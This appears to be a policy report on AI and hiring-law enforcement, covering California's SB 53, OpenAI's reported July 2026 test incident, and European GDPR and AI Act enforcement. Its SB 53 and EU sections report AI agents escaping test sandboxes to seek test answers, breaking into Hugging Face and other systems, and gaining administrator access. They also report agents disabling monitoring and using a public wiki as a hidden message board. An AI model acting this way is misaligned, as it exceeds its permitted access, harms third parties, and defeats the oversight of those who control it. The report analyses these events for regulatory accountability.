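The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law mainly by responding to complaints. This works when a shop overcharges, because the customer has the receipt, but a rejected job applicant usually can't tell whether software was involved. The notice is supposed to tell them, so an employer that illegally omits it also makes a complaint less likely.

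In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, published *Enforcement of Local Law 144*, about the New York City law that requires bias audits of automated hiring tools. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, had received only two complaints about these tools in about two years. When the comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 helpline, 75 percent never reached the department, so some applicants may have tried to complain and failed.

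The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 instances of potential non-compliance. These were only potential because the auditors, like the students, had difficulty establishing who was covered. But the definition alone can't explain so large a gap, so the department was missing problems even at the companies it reviewed.

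The penalties themselves are not trivial. A first violation costs up to $500 and later ones up to $1,500 each, and every day of unlawful use can count separately. A year's use could therefore cost as much as

$500 + 364 × $1,500 = $546,500

If an audit cost an employer $20,000, about a 3.7 percent chance of paying that maximum fine would be enough to make the audit worthwhile. There were only two complaints in two years across the whole city, so an employer had little reason to think the chance was that high. Finding more violations would do more to encourage audits than raising the fine.

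Local Law 144 may still have affected the 18 employers that published audits, but Wright and colleagues had no earlier figures to compare with those audits. The law also gave students and state auditors a specific public document to look for, and by looking for it they discovered that the law was working badly. Outsiders have no similar way to check an unwritten promise to hire fairly.

The most useful fix would be for the city to require every large employer to file a short declaration saying whether it uses a covered tool. The employer would attach the audit if it does and give the reason if it does not. Inspectors could then check a random sample against employers' software contracts and their instructions to recruiters. Failing to file would itself be a violation, and inspectors could prove that a declaration was false.

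## California's frontier AI law and the OpenAI hacking incident

Employers can often decide whether New York City's hiring law applies to them. California's SB 53 gives developers less discretion, because coverage depends on how much computing power they use and on their revenue. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, but when OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems that July, OpenAI had no clear duty to tell the state.

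### What SB 53 requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as one that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, including any later fine-tuning. Most duties fall on "large" frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) estimates that only a few companies may currently qualify.

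SB 53 requires a large developer to publish and follow a safety framework that describes how it approaches ten subjects, such as the thresholds at which it treats a model as dangerous, its use of outside evaluators, and the protection of unreleased model weights. Another of the ten is risk from the company's internal use of its own models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The law sets no standard for any of these subjects, and the company can rewrite its framework as long as it publishes any important change, with its reasons, within 30 days.

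By the day it releases a new model, the company must publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how far outsiders took part in them. It must also regularly send the state confidential summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. The ban on misleading statements covers statements about catastrophic risk and about compliance with the framework, but exempts reasonable statements made in good faith.

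Developers must report critical safety incidents to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The public can't obtain these reports under California's public records law. From January 2027, the office must give the legislature and the governor an annual summary that doesn't identify the companies.

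SB 53 protects employees whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can warn the state attorney general or federal authorities about a breach of the law, or about a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. If an employee shows that a warning contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Other staff must rely on California's general whistleblower law.

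Only the attorney general can sue for a penalty, which can't exceed $1 million per violation. For the smallest company that qualifies as large under the law, the maximum is 0.2 percent of annual revenue. Gallagher doubts that the penalty deters OpenAI, which investors valued at $730 billion.

### The veto and the compromise

SB 53 was State Senator Scott Wiener's second attempt to regulate frontier models. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed the first, a stricter bill called SB 1047, in 2024. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* quotes Newsom's objection that a bill covering only the most expensive, large-scale models could "give the public a false sense of security".

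Critics of weak oversight also argue that a law can reassure people too much, but they usually do so to demand a stronger one. Newsom used the argument to reject SB 1047, then signed SB 53, a milder law that also concentrates on the largest models. If his objection to SB 1047 was right, it seems to apply to SB 53 too.

Legislators weakened SB 53 further before passing it. To address opponents' concerns, they removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, according to the California State Assembly committee's analysis. They also removed the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the law covers.

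New York and Illinois then passed similar laws. *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* (Gluck, 2026) notes that Governor Kathy Hochul's amendments brought New York's law closer to California's. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes the three states' laws as close to a national standard because the largest developers operate in all three.

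| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Same as New York |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |
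| Whistleblower protection in the law | Yes | No | Yes |

Illinois requires the kind of audit that California dropped. Each large developer will have to hire an independent auditor to check whether it follows its framework, and publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report. The law includes rules on auditors' competence and conflicts of interest, but the developer still hires the auditor, as polluting plants did under the old system in Gujarat. The developer also writes the framework, so a company with a lax one could pass easily.

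The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends the three states' general approach, arguing that mandatory transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

### The July break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models, including an unreleased one, could hack. The models left their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. According to OpenAI, the models were looking for answers to the test.

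Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it, and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models were responsible. California says that the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of AI agents, and that OpenAI learned of it only when Hugging Face contacted the company.

SB 53 requires a report for four kinds of incident.

| Critical safety incident under SB 53 | The July break-in |
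|---|---|
| Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this causes death or injury | No known death or injury |
| A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm | No known harm on this scale, which means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage |
| A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or injury | Loss of control, but no known death or injury |
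| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable |

The fourth kind has an exception for tests designed to make a model deceive its developer. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking, so the exception does not cover it, although KQED reports that SB 53 expressly excludes this kind of test. OpenAI may therefore have owed the state a report if its models deceived the people or systems monitoring them and this showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Politico reported that the incident fell outside the law's disclosure rules, according to The Next Web.

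This uncertainty matters because the developer is the first to decide whether an incident qualifies. If it decides that an incident doesn't, it files nothing, and the state may never learn that the incident might have qualified. Members of the public can also report incidents, but only if they know about them.

New York's and Illinois's shorter deadlines would not have solved the problem because, according to KPMG, all three laws share the same definition of a critical safety incident.

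### From a letter to a subpoena

Fifteen state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI after the break-in. According to the Pennsylvania Attorney General, they wanted OpenAI to stop the testing that had led to the break-in until it could show that such tests were safe. They also asked it to protect employees who reported harmful conduct from retaliation. Alabama's attorney general followed with a subpoena, which, unlike the letter, can compel a company to act.

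On 21 August OpenAI published its request for a stronger SB 53. The company wanted the law to cover models during training and testing, and to make developers monitor them for serious incidents. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity protections throughout a model's development. The Next Web notes that no other major AI developer had yet called for changes to the law.

OpenAI proposed a narrow definition of an incident, though. It would cover conduct that could breach another company's security and expose its confidential information, as at Hugging Face. It would probably not cover a model that escaped and did something less harmful. The day before OpenAI announced its role in the break-in, it disclosed one such case, in which an unreleased model left its test environment and posted on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Regulators would want to know about such escapes because they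 can be early signs of worse ones.

California opened a formal investigation and served a subpoena on OpenAI on 30 September. The state was also monitoring whether the wider AI industry complied with California law, according to *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026). The European Commission questioned OpenAI about the break-in too.

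Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, already had an agreement with OpenAI on safety. OpenAI began as a charity, and Bonta's office spent a year and a half investigating its plans to restructure. In October 2025 the office announced that it had negotiated concessions, which it said ensured that OpenAI would prioritise safety, use its charitable assets for their intended purpose and stay in California (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan*, 2025).

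The 2025 agreement gave Bonta a commitment that applied to OpenAI alone and did not depend on SB 53's definitions. Bonta had more leverage before OpenAI completed its restructuring than afterwards. The agreement did not prevent the July break-in, and a general promise to prioritise safety is harder to enforce than a specific duty to monitor tests.

### California's lawsuit

California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The first page of the Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two older laws but not SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair and deceptive business practices, and the other law lets the state act against a public nuisance, a condition that endangers or interferes with the public.

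Bonta accuses OpenAI of misleading people about its safeguards. The company had told the public it kept its experiments under strict control and constant oversight. Bonta says that in the weeks before the break-in, it ignored or missed signs that its agents had already left the test environment and were misusing other organisations' resources. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) also reports an allegation that OpenAI did not build the continuous monitoring its own Preparedness Framework called for.

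OpenAI reportedly told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta alleges that agents attacked or entered public information websites, databases of widely used code, and foreign government databases containing sensitive health information. Agents also allegedly gained administrator-level access to critical systems at OpenAI. The total of more than 80 doesn't show how serious most of the incidents were, since a brief escape with no consequences might count the same as the attack on Hugging Face.

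Bonta wanted details of every incident and says OpenAI refused to provide them. Its subpoena responses allegedly consisted of "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. If so, even an official with subpoena power had trouble obtaining information, the first of the four steps of oversight.

OpenAI disputes this account. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, quotes a spokesperson who said the company had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and the lawsuit appeared to single out OpenAI over a problem every major AI lab had identified.

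Bonta has asked the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the ones he considers unlawful. According to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026), the state also wants OpenAI to repay people and organisations that lost money, and to pay up to $2,500 per violation for each defendant.

The size of the penalty would depend on what the court counted as a violation. The complaint names two OpenAI entities, the foundation and the company. If the court counted 80 losses of control as one violation each for both of them, the maximum would be

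80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

That is less than the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. If the court instead found that both had misled a million customers and counted each customer separately, the maximum would be $5 billion.

An order to change how OpenAI tests its models could matter more than either sum. This may be why Bonta turned to older laws, since SB 53 lets the attorney general seek only a financial penalty for violations of its rules on frameworks and reporting. The older laws also don't require the state to show a risk of mass death or $1 billion in damage.

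### Two alleged breaches of SB 53

The Midas Project has twice accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53. The first accusation, in February, was about GPT-5.3-Codex. Nolan reports that OpenAI relied on indirect tests and the opinion of internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, when it judged that the model could not work independently for long. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the relevant documents and rejected OpenAI's claim that the framework was ambiguous.

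The second accusation came in September and is easier to check. OpenAI had published its Frontier Governance Framework in May to satisfy the law. In it, OpenAI promised to assess each new model for four dangers: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It also promised to assign a risk tier from one to three for each danger.

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, found no such tiers in the safety reports for three later releases: a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself, and GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It had assessed GPT-5.6 and Astra under its older Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach, and had given Astra the highest rating for cyber risk. But according to the Midas Project, that framework does not assess loss of control,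 the danger that the July break-in had just demonstrated.

Anyone can check whether a published report includes a risk tier, so this accusation depends much less on interpretation than the one about GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI may have assigned the tiers internally without publishing them, in which case the dispute would be about whether it had promised to publish them. If each of the three releases counted as one violation, the maximum penalty would be $3 million.

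By early December, California had announced no penalty for either alleged breach. The Midas Project can't bring its own case because only the attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53.

Other groups have also turned to older law. On 12 November, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking the court to block further development of the most advanced models. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), the nonprofits rely on California's ban on unfair business practices and quote company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity. They want a far more drastic remedy than Bonta does, and they face a harder task because private plaintiffs under the Unfair Competition Law must show they lost money or property.

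### Did the law miss its first test?

The case against SB 53 is strongest on reporting. Legislators wrote the law partly because they feared that developers would lose control of AI, but when OpenAI lost control of its AI, the law did not clearly require the company to report it. Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told KQED that the law was still strong but that work on it was not finished because AI keeps changing.

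A broader definition would have made little difference to what people learned about the Hugging Face attack, because Hugging Face had already announced it and OpenAI admitted responsibility sooner than a 15-day deadline would have required. It would have mattered much more for the other incidents. If OpenAI had been required to report each loss of control, the state could have known about many of them before July, and officials might have asked why they kept happening. Instead, Bonta's office learned the total only after it began investigating a serious attack.

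SB 53 may have given the state information the public can't see. OpenAI has to send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. If a summary described agents escaping during tests, the state had a warning and did not act on it in time. If none did, OpenAI either had not assessed that risk or had not considered it catastrophic.

Defenders can answer that Bonta is now using OpenAI's published promises against it, which is roughly how they expected "trust but verify" to work. SB 53 also leaves all existing law in force, so it did not hinder Bonta's lawsuit. That counts against the charge that a weak law displaces something better, at least in California.

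OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework before SB 53 existed, and the ban on deceptive business practices is decades older than the law. Bonta could probably have brought much the same case without SB 53. The lawsuit therefore shows that a published promise can create legal risk for a company, but it is only weak evidence that SB 53 itself constrains developers.

SB 53 could matter more for how other companies respond. A company that saw OpenAI in court over its safety promises might otherwise stop making any, but SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework. They could still make the framework vaguer, as critics say Anthropic did. Combining a compulsory framework with an older law that has stronger remedies is more promising than relying on either alone, but it needs minimum standards for what the framework contains.

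From the record so far, SB 53 failed to bring loss-of-control incidents to light, and nobody knows yet whether the older laws will change how OpenAI tests its models. A court order or a settlement that imposes specific duties would make the defenders' argument much stronger. If the case ends with a small payment and no change to testing, the critics will have been right about enforcement as well as reporting.

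### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI did change some of its practices after July, though several pressures arrived at once.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did | What came before |
|---|---|---|
| 21 July | Disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face | Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July |
| August | Asked for a stronger SB 53 and was rewriting its Preparedness Framework | The break-in and the publicity about it |
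| 25 September to 1 October | Paused training of its most capable models | California's formal investigation |
| Early October | Reported that agents inside the company could disable monitoring | California's subpoena of 30 September |
| By 16 November | Published a technical report and an independent one, notified affected organisations, strengthened safeguards in its research systems, and created a framework for disclosing misbehaviour by its models | All of the above |
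| 16 November | Announced that outside assessors would work with the company | Sam Altman's pledge of 12 September |

The reports and notifications informed outsiders, while the pause and the new safeguards changed what OpenAI did with its models. No penalty or court order led to any of these steps. OpenAI announced the outside assessors on the day California sued, but the lawsuit can't have been the original cause because Altman had made his pledge two months earlier.

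The break-in is the simplest explanation for the new safeguards. OpenAI had embarrassed itself in front of its customers, and its agents had allegedly compromised the company's own systems, so it had good reason to improve security even if no official had written to it. The Next Web also attributes the rewriting of the Preparedness Framework to the agents' escape.

The training pause is harder to explain. It began while California was investigating, but five days before the subpoena. It lasted less than a week and applied to training, whereas the attorneys general had asked OpenAI to stop the tests that led to the break-in. Before crediting the investigation, one would want to see internal messages from September in which managers gave it as a reason to pause. Bonta's lawyers may be able to obtain them if the case proceeds.

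OpenAI complains that California has singled it out. Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their models had escaped from tests, but California did not sue them along with OpenAI, so comparing the three companies is another way to measure the lawsuit's effect. If OpenAI now monitors its tests much more closely than the other two do, and did not before November, the lawsuit is a likely reason. If all three improve at the same pace, the break-ins or their customers' reactions probably mattered more.

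## European enforcement under data protection law and the AI Act

European regulators could act against AI companies years before the AI Act took effect. Since 2018 the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has let national authorities fine companies that misuse personal data and order them to stop using it. Italy used one such order to get OpenAI to change ChatGPT within a month. Fines of nearly €100 million on Clearview AI, an American face-recognition company, had no comparable effect.

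### Italy suspends ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023 a fault let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, temporarily banned OpenAI from processing Italian users' personal data, and OpenAI took the service offline in Italy. On 11 April the Garante set conditions for lifting the ban, and ChatGPT returned on 28 April.

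By then OpenAI had expanded its privacy policy, put it where people could read it before registering, and created a way to have inaccurate personal information erased, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy’s Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT*. A new form let all European users object to the use of their data for training, though ThePrint reported that OpenAI asked them for detailed personal information and for prompts showing that ChatGPT had used their data. OpenAI also promised to check the age of new users in Italy. ANSA's *More transparency, user rights from ChatGPT* (2023) notes that some of the new information also reached people outside Europe.

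This is strong evidence of constraint. OpenAI acted within weeks, made its changes in response to written conditions, and offered the age check only in Italy, which had demanded one. But the changes were modest. OpenAI did not have to withdraw or retrain its model, and the Garante continued to investigate whether the training had been lawful.

In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month information campaign in the Italian media. It found, among other things, that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on personal data without an adequate legal basis. It also found that OpenAI had never run an earlier campaign that the 2023 conditions required by 15 May of that year. If so, OpenAI met the conditions for returning to Italy but missed one that fell due afterwards.

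A Rome court annulled the fine in March 2026 without deciding whether OpenAI had broken the law. PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15m fine* (2026) explains that under the GDPR a company mainly answers to the authority in the country where it has its European base. OpenAI had no such base when the Garante first intervened, but Ireland's authority recognised its new Irish subsidiary in February 2024, nine months before the fine. The court held that the case should then have gone to the Irish authority, where other national authorities had already sent their OpenAI files. The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) counts the annulled fine as the only one that regulators had imposed over generative AI under the GDPR.

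Moving a case to Ireland doesn't make a penalty likely. The privacy group noyb calculated in 2025 that large firms had paid only 0.6 percent of the fines the Irish data protection authority had imposed on them. Many of those fines were still under appeal, so the share may rise.

### Clearview ignores its fines

Clearview collects photographs of faces from the internet and sells police a tool for searching them. In 2022 the Italian, Greek and French authorities each fined it €20 million and ordered it to delete its data on people in their countries. The French authority fined it another €5.2 million in 2023 because it had not shown that it had complied. In 2024 the Dutch authority added a €30.5 million fine, bringing the total to €95.7 million, and observed that the earlier fines did not seem to have changed the company's behaviour.

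Clearview said it had no office or customers in the EU and called the Dutch decision unenforceable. In October 2025 noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria against Clearview and its managers, accusing the company of ignoring European authorities. None of the four authorities had announced collecting any money.

Clearview changes its conduct when a court can enforce a ruling against it. In 2022 it settled a lawsuit in Illinois by agreeing to stop selling access to its face database to most private companies in the United States. European regulators can penalize Clearview's customers more easily than Clearview itself. In 2021 Sweden's data protection authority fined the Swedish police for using Clearview unlawfully.

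### Grok and the sexualised images

Regulators had a different kind of leverage over Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's xAI built into the social network X. From late December 2025, users had Grok alter photos of women, and in some cases children, to make them appear almost undressed. On 9 January 2026, X limited Grok's image tools on the network to paying subscribers. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok over the next two days. On 12 January, Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened an investigation under a law that lets it fine a company up to 10 percent of its worldwide revenue and ask a court to block a service.

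On 14 January X announced that Grok's account on the network would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothes, even for subscribers. It also said it would stop users from generating such images in countries where this was illegal.

The European Commission opened a formal investigation under the EU's law on online platforms on 26 January, and Ireland's data protection authority began an inquiry in February. Both came too late to have directly caused the changes, although the Commission had already ordered X to keep its records about Grok. X also faced public anger and pressure from politicians. The country-by-country restriction is the best sign that law mattered, since a company worried only about its reputation would have had little reason to vary the restriction by country. It also suggests that X was willing to keep offering the feature where no law forbade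 it.

EU legislators have since banned AI systems that generate non-consensual sexually explicit content or child sexual abuse material. The ban applies from 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

### Market access and fines

| Case | Pressure from regulators | What the company did |
|---|---|---|
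| ChatGPT | Temporary ban in Italy, with conditions for ending it | Met most of the conditions in under a month |
| ChatGPT | €15 million fine | Appealed and won |
| Clearview | €95.7 million in fines and penalties | Disputed the authorities' power over it |
| Grok | Blocks in two countries and the threat of one in Britain | Restricted the feature within days |

A ban starts costing a company money immediately, while a fine may cost it nothing for years. Suppose a company thinks it has a 5 percent chance of having to pay a €20 million fine, because it could win on appeal or has no assets in the country. The fine's expected cost is then €1 million. If the company earns €3 million a month in that country, a ban costs it that much in ten days, and the losses continue until it complies or wins in court.

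Yet a ban gives a regulator no leverage over a company that earns nothing in the country. European authorities therefore had little power over Clearview, which had photographs of people in Europe but did its business elsewhere. Frontier developers are much easier to pressure because they want European customers.

### What the AI Act requires of model developers

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. Every developer of such a model must document how it works, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers whose models could cause large-scale harm, which the Act calls systemic risk, must also notify the Commission, assess and reduce the risks, secure the model, and report serious incidents without undue delay. The risks include cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and loss of control over the AI.

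These heavier duties cover models that took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53. Models already on the market when the rules took effect have until August 2027 to comply (EU Reporter, 2025).

The Act describes the duties in general terms, and a Code of Practice sets out how a developer can meet them. The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing it is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must meet the duties in some other way.

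The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) sets out the Code's detailed requirements for assigning responsibility for risk. A developer must decide who oversees risk, who owns it, who supports and monitors its management, and who provides assurance that this work is sound. It must describe these roles in its safety framework and give the people in them enough staff, money, information and computing power. This could help the powerless safety reviewers Frimpong described. The resources matter more than the titles, because a company could meet much of the requirement with an organisation chart.

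### The enforcement ladder

On 2 August 2026, a year after the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began, the Commission gained the power to enforce them through its AI Office. The Commission supervises these models itself, so a case doesn't pass to another authority when a developer opens its first European subsidiary, the kind of transfer that undid the Italian fine.

| Step | What the Commission can do | Reported use by early December 2026 |
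|---|---|---|
| Compliance dialogue | Discuss a developer's practices informally | Since 2025 |
| Information request | Ask for documents and answers | August and October 2026 |
| Evaluation | Demand access to a model and test it | None |
| Order | Make a developer comply or reduce risks; restrict, withdraw or recall a model | None |
| Fine | Charge up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None |

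Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, adds two details that strengthen the lower steps. The Commission can fine a developer for giving false, incomplete or misleading answers, or for refusing access to a model, without proving that the model was dangerous. Before issuing an order, it normally holds a structured dialogue in which the developer can offer voluntary commitments that the Commission then makes binding, which could make them enforceable.

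The maximum European fine is also far above California's. It is €15 million or 3 percent of turnover, whichever is higher, so it exceeds €15 million once turnover passes €500 million. SB 53's duties for large developers start at a similar size, but its maximum fine is $1 million per violation. For a developer with a turnover of €10 billion, the European maximum is €300 million.

The AI Act's enforcement ladder closely resembles the pyramid in responsive regulation. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* (2026) calls dialogue its "first tool of choice" and says that "in one important way, nothing changes in August". Withdrawal may be a weak threat, because removing a widely used model would disrupt thousands of European businesses, and the Commission may hesitate to do it except in an emergency. A recall also can't bring back every copy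 of a model that people have already downloaded.

### The first four months

Accounts disagree about when the Commission first used its powers, partly because it confirmed the step more than once. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers, dates the first formal requests to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Two days later Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv in an interview that the Commission had used the powers that week (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). The same day a spokesman said more than 30 companies had received requests, according to Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026). The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) gives the date 1 September,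 when the Commission confirmed the requests to reporters again.

More than 30 companies had to explain how they complied with copyright rules. Some developers of the most advanced models also had to describe how they stopped people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they gave outside evaluators, what they did with evaluators' recommendations, and how they monitored a model after release. If a company does not reply, the Commission can send a second request and then fine the company if it still does not reply.

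Virkkunen said the Commission had left out some developers because it was already in close contact with them. The Commission did not say whether these included OpenAI and Anthropic, which had both admitted in July that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests, three of them in Anthropic's case. A company in close contact with the Commission may therefore have faced fewer formal questions than one with no such incidents.

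The Commission's tone hardened in September. OpenAI confirmed on 5 September that its agents had used a wiki in the Austrian city of Graz as a message board, and two days later the Commission confirmed that the company had filed an incident report. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, would not say when the report had arrived. The date matters because, according to The Next Web, OpenAI's leaders had known about the episode for weeks before confirming it. On 11 September Regnier warned that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models".

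By 9 October the Commission had sent questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, as *KI-Angriffe* (2026), a report from the news agency dpa-AFX, shows. It had judged the documents that the companies had volunteered to be insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises reporting by Euronews. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, lists what the Commission wanted to know:

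- how many incidents there had been, and where they had affected the EU;
- how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices;
- whether, as reports suggested, new frontier models were becoming harder to monitor.

The second of these is unusual because it concerns a change in conduct as well as a policy. A full answer with dates would help outsiders judge whether the companies acted before regulators intervened, but the Commission has not published the replies.

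The European Commission was still assessing OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies in early December. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relays a Bloomberg report that the Commission was preparing to formally investigate both companies, possibly starting that month or in January.

Any case under the AI Act would have to overcome its exemption for research activities, because both companies' models escaped during tests. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. In October, legal experts questioned whether the Act covers such failures. California had a similar problem with SB 53, and its attorney general turned to older laws, but the Commission can at least ask its questions under the AI Act itself.

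### Self-declarations and staff

In November three civil society groups, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, published an open letter to EU leaders, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. According to Uuk's summary, they object that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. The groups want the EU to build the capacity to verify those claims, for example about computing power and test results, and to follow information requests with the later enforcement steps if necessary.

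A developer has to notify the Commission if it uses more than 10²⁵ operations to train a model. A developer that used 1.05 × 10²⁵ could appear to fall below this threshold by reporting 0.95 × 10²⁵, an understatement of about 10 percent. Without access to the company's records, the Commission would have trouble noticing. Self-declaration is still useful when false answers are punishable, because it gives the regulator a specific statement to check. The Commission could then repeat a sample of the developer's tests, much as engineers re-checked the pollution audits in Gujarat.

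Repeating developers' tests takes skilled people. Before the enforcement powers took effect, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by Pour Demain that found the office's planned staffing and budget inadequate and recommended having at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Pour Demain campaigns for stricter enforcement, so it has a reason to ask for more. But even 40 people would have little time for each model if several developers each released a new one every few months.

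A panel of 60 independent experts advises the Commission, and an Oxford professor guides its work on testing models. By 10 September the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The Commission has also opened confidential channels for whistleblowers and for companies that build products on someone else's model, who could give it information that a developer has left out of its answers.

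### The postponed rules

While the Commission began enforcing the rules on general-purpose models, legislators postponed another large part of the Act, the rules on high-risk AI. These rules cover uses such as screening job applicants and include the Act's duty of human review. Most were due to apply in August 2026, but a 2026 amending law, the AI Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027. It postponed the rules for AI inside regulated products to 2 August 2028.

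The Commission had proposed the delay in November 2025, when the technical standards that companies would use to comply were not ready. That is a fair reason to wait, because a company can't be sure of meeting an unfinished standard. But the 16-month postponement meant that a firm that spent money to be ready by August 2026 gained no legal advantage over a competitor that had done nothing and hoped for a delay. Companies may therefore be less willing to prepare in time for the 2027 deadline.

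Although the amending law weakened some rules, it added the ban on sexual images and, according to *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, gave the AI Office new enforcement powers. It left the Commission's authority over general-purpose models in place.

### Conduct before enforcement

From August 2025 to August 2026, developers of general-purpose models had duties under the AI Act that the Commission could not yet enforce. If legal duties are enough to constrain developers without enforcement, developers should have complied during that year.

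Developers cooperated with the EU only in part. Most developers of the most advanced models signed the Code of Practice, and the Commission reports that they shared information and discussed how to improve their practices. Anthropic offered ENISA access to its Mythos model before the Commission had the power to require access to any model. But according to Bertuzzi (2026), an AI Office official said in March 2026 that larger developers had been hesitant to share information, even in the mandatory summaries of their training data, while smaller ones were more forthcoming. In August Euractiv found that many developers' summaries were sketchy or missing.

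Publishing the summary takes far less work than making a model safe, but it can expose a developer to copyright lawsuits. Developers were more willing to sign a code than to publish something that could be used against them in court, which is roughly what the deterrence model would predict.

There is less evidence about changes to the models themselves. The Centre for the Governance of AI's figures on delayed European releases don't separate delays caused by the AI Act from those caused by data protection rules or commercial choices. OpenAI filed an incident report with the Commission after the Graz episode, which is more than SB 53 clearly required of it after the Hugging Face attack. That report gave the Commission information, but it doesn't show that OpenAI ran its next test differently.

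### What the next year would have to show

The training summaries offer the easiest test of whether enforcement improves compliance. Researchers could record which developers had published an adequate summary by 24 August 2026 and check again a year later. The Commission chose which developers to send requests to partly because they had published nothing, so researchers would need to compare them with developers that had been equally slow but received no request. If the developers that received requests improved much more, the requests probably worked.

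Because older models have a later deadline, a developer must already publish a summary for a model it released in September 2025 but has until August 2027 to publish one for a model it released in June 2025. If it publishes only the summary for the September model before then, the legal duty is a better explanation than a general commitment to openness.

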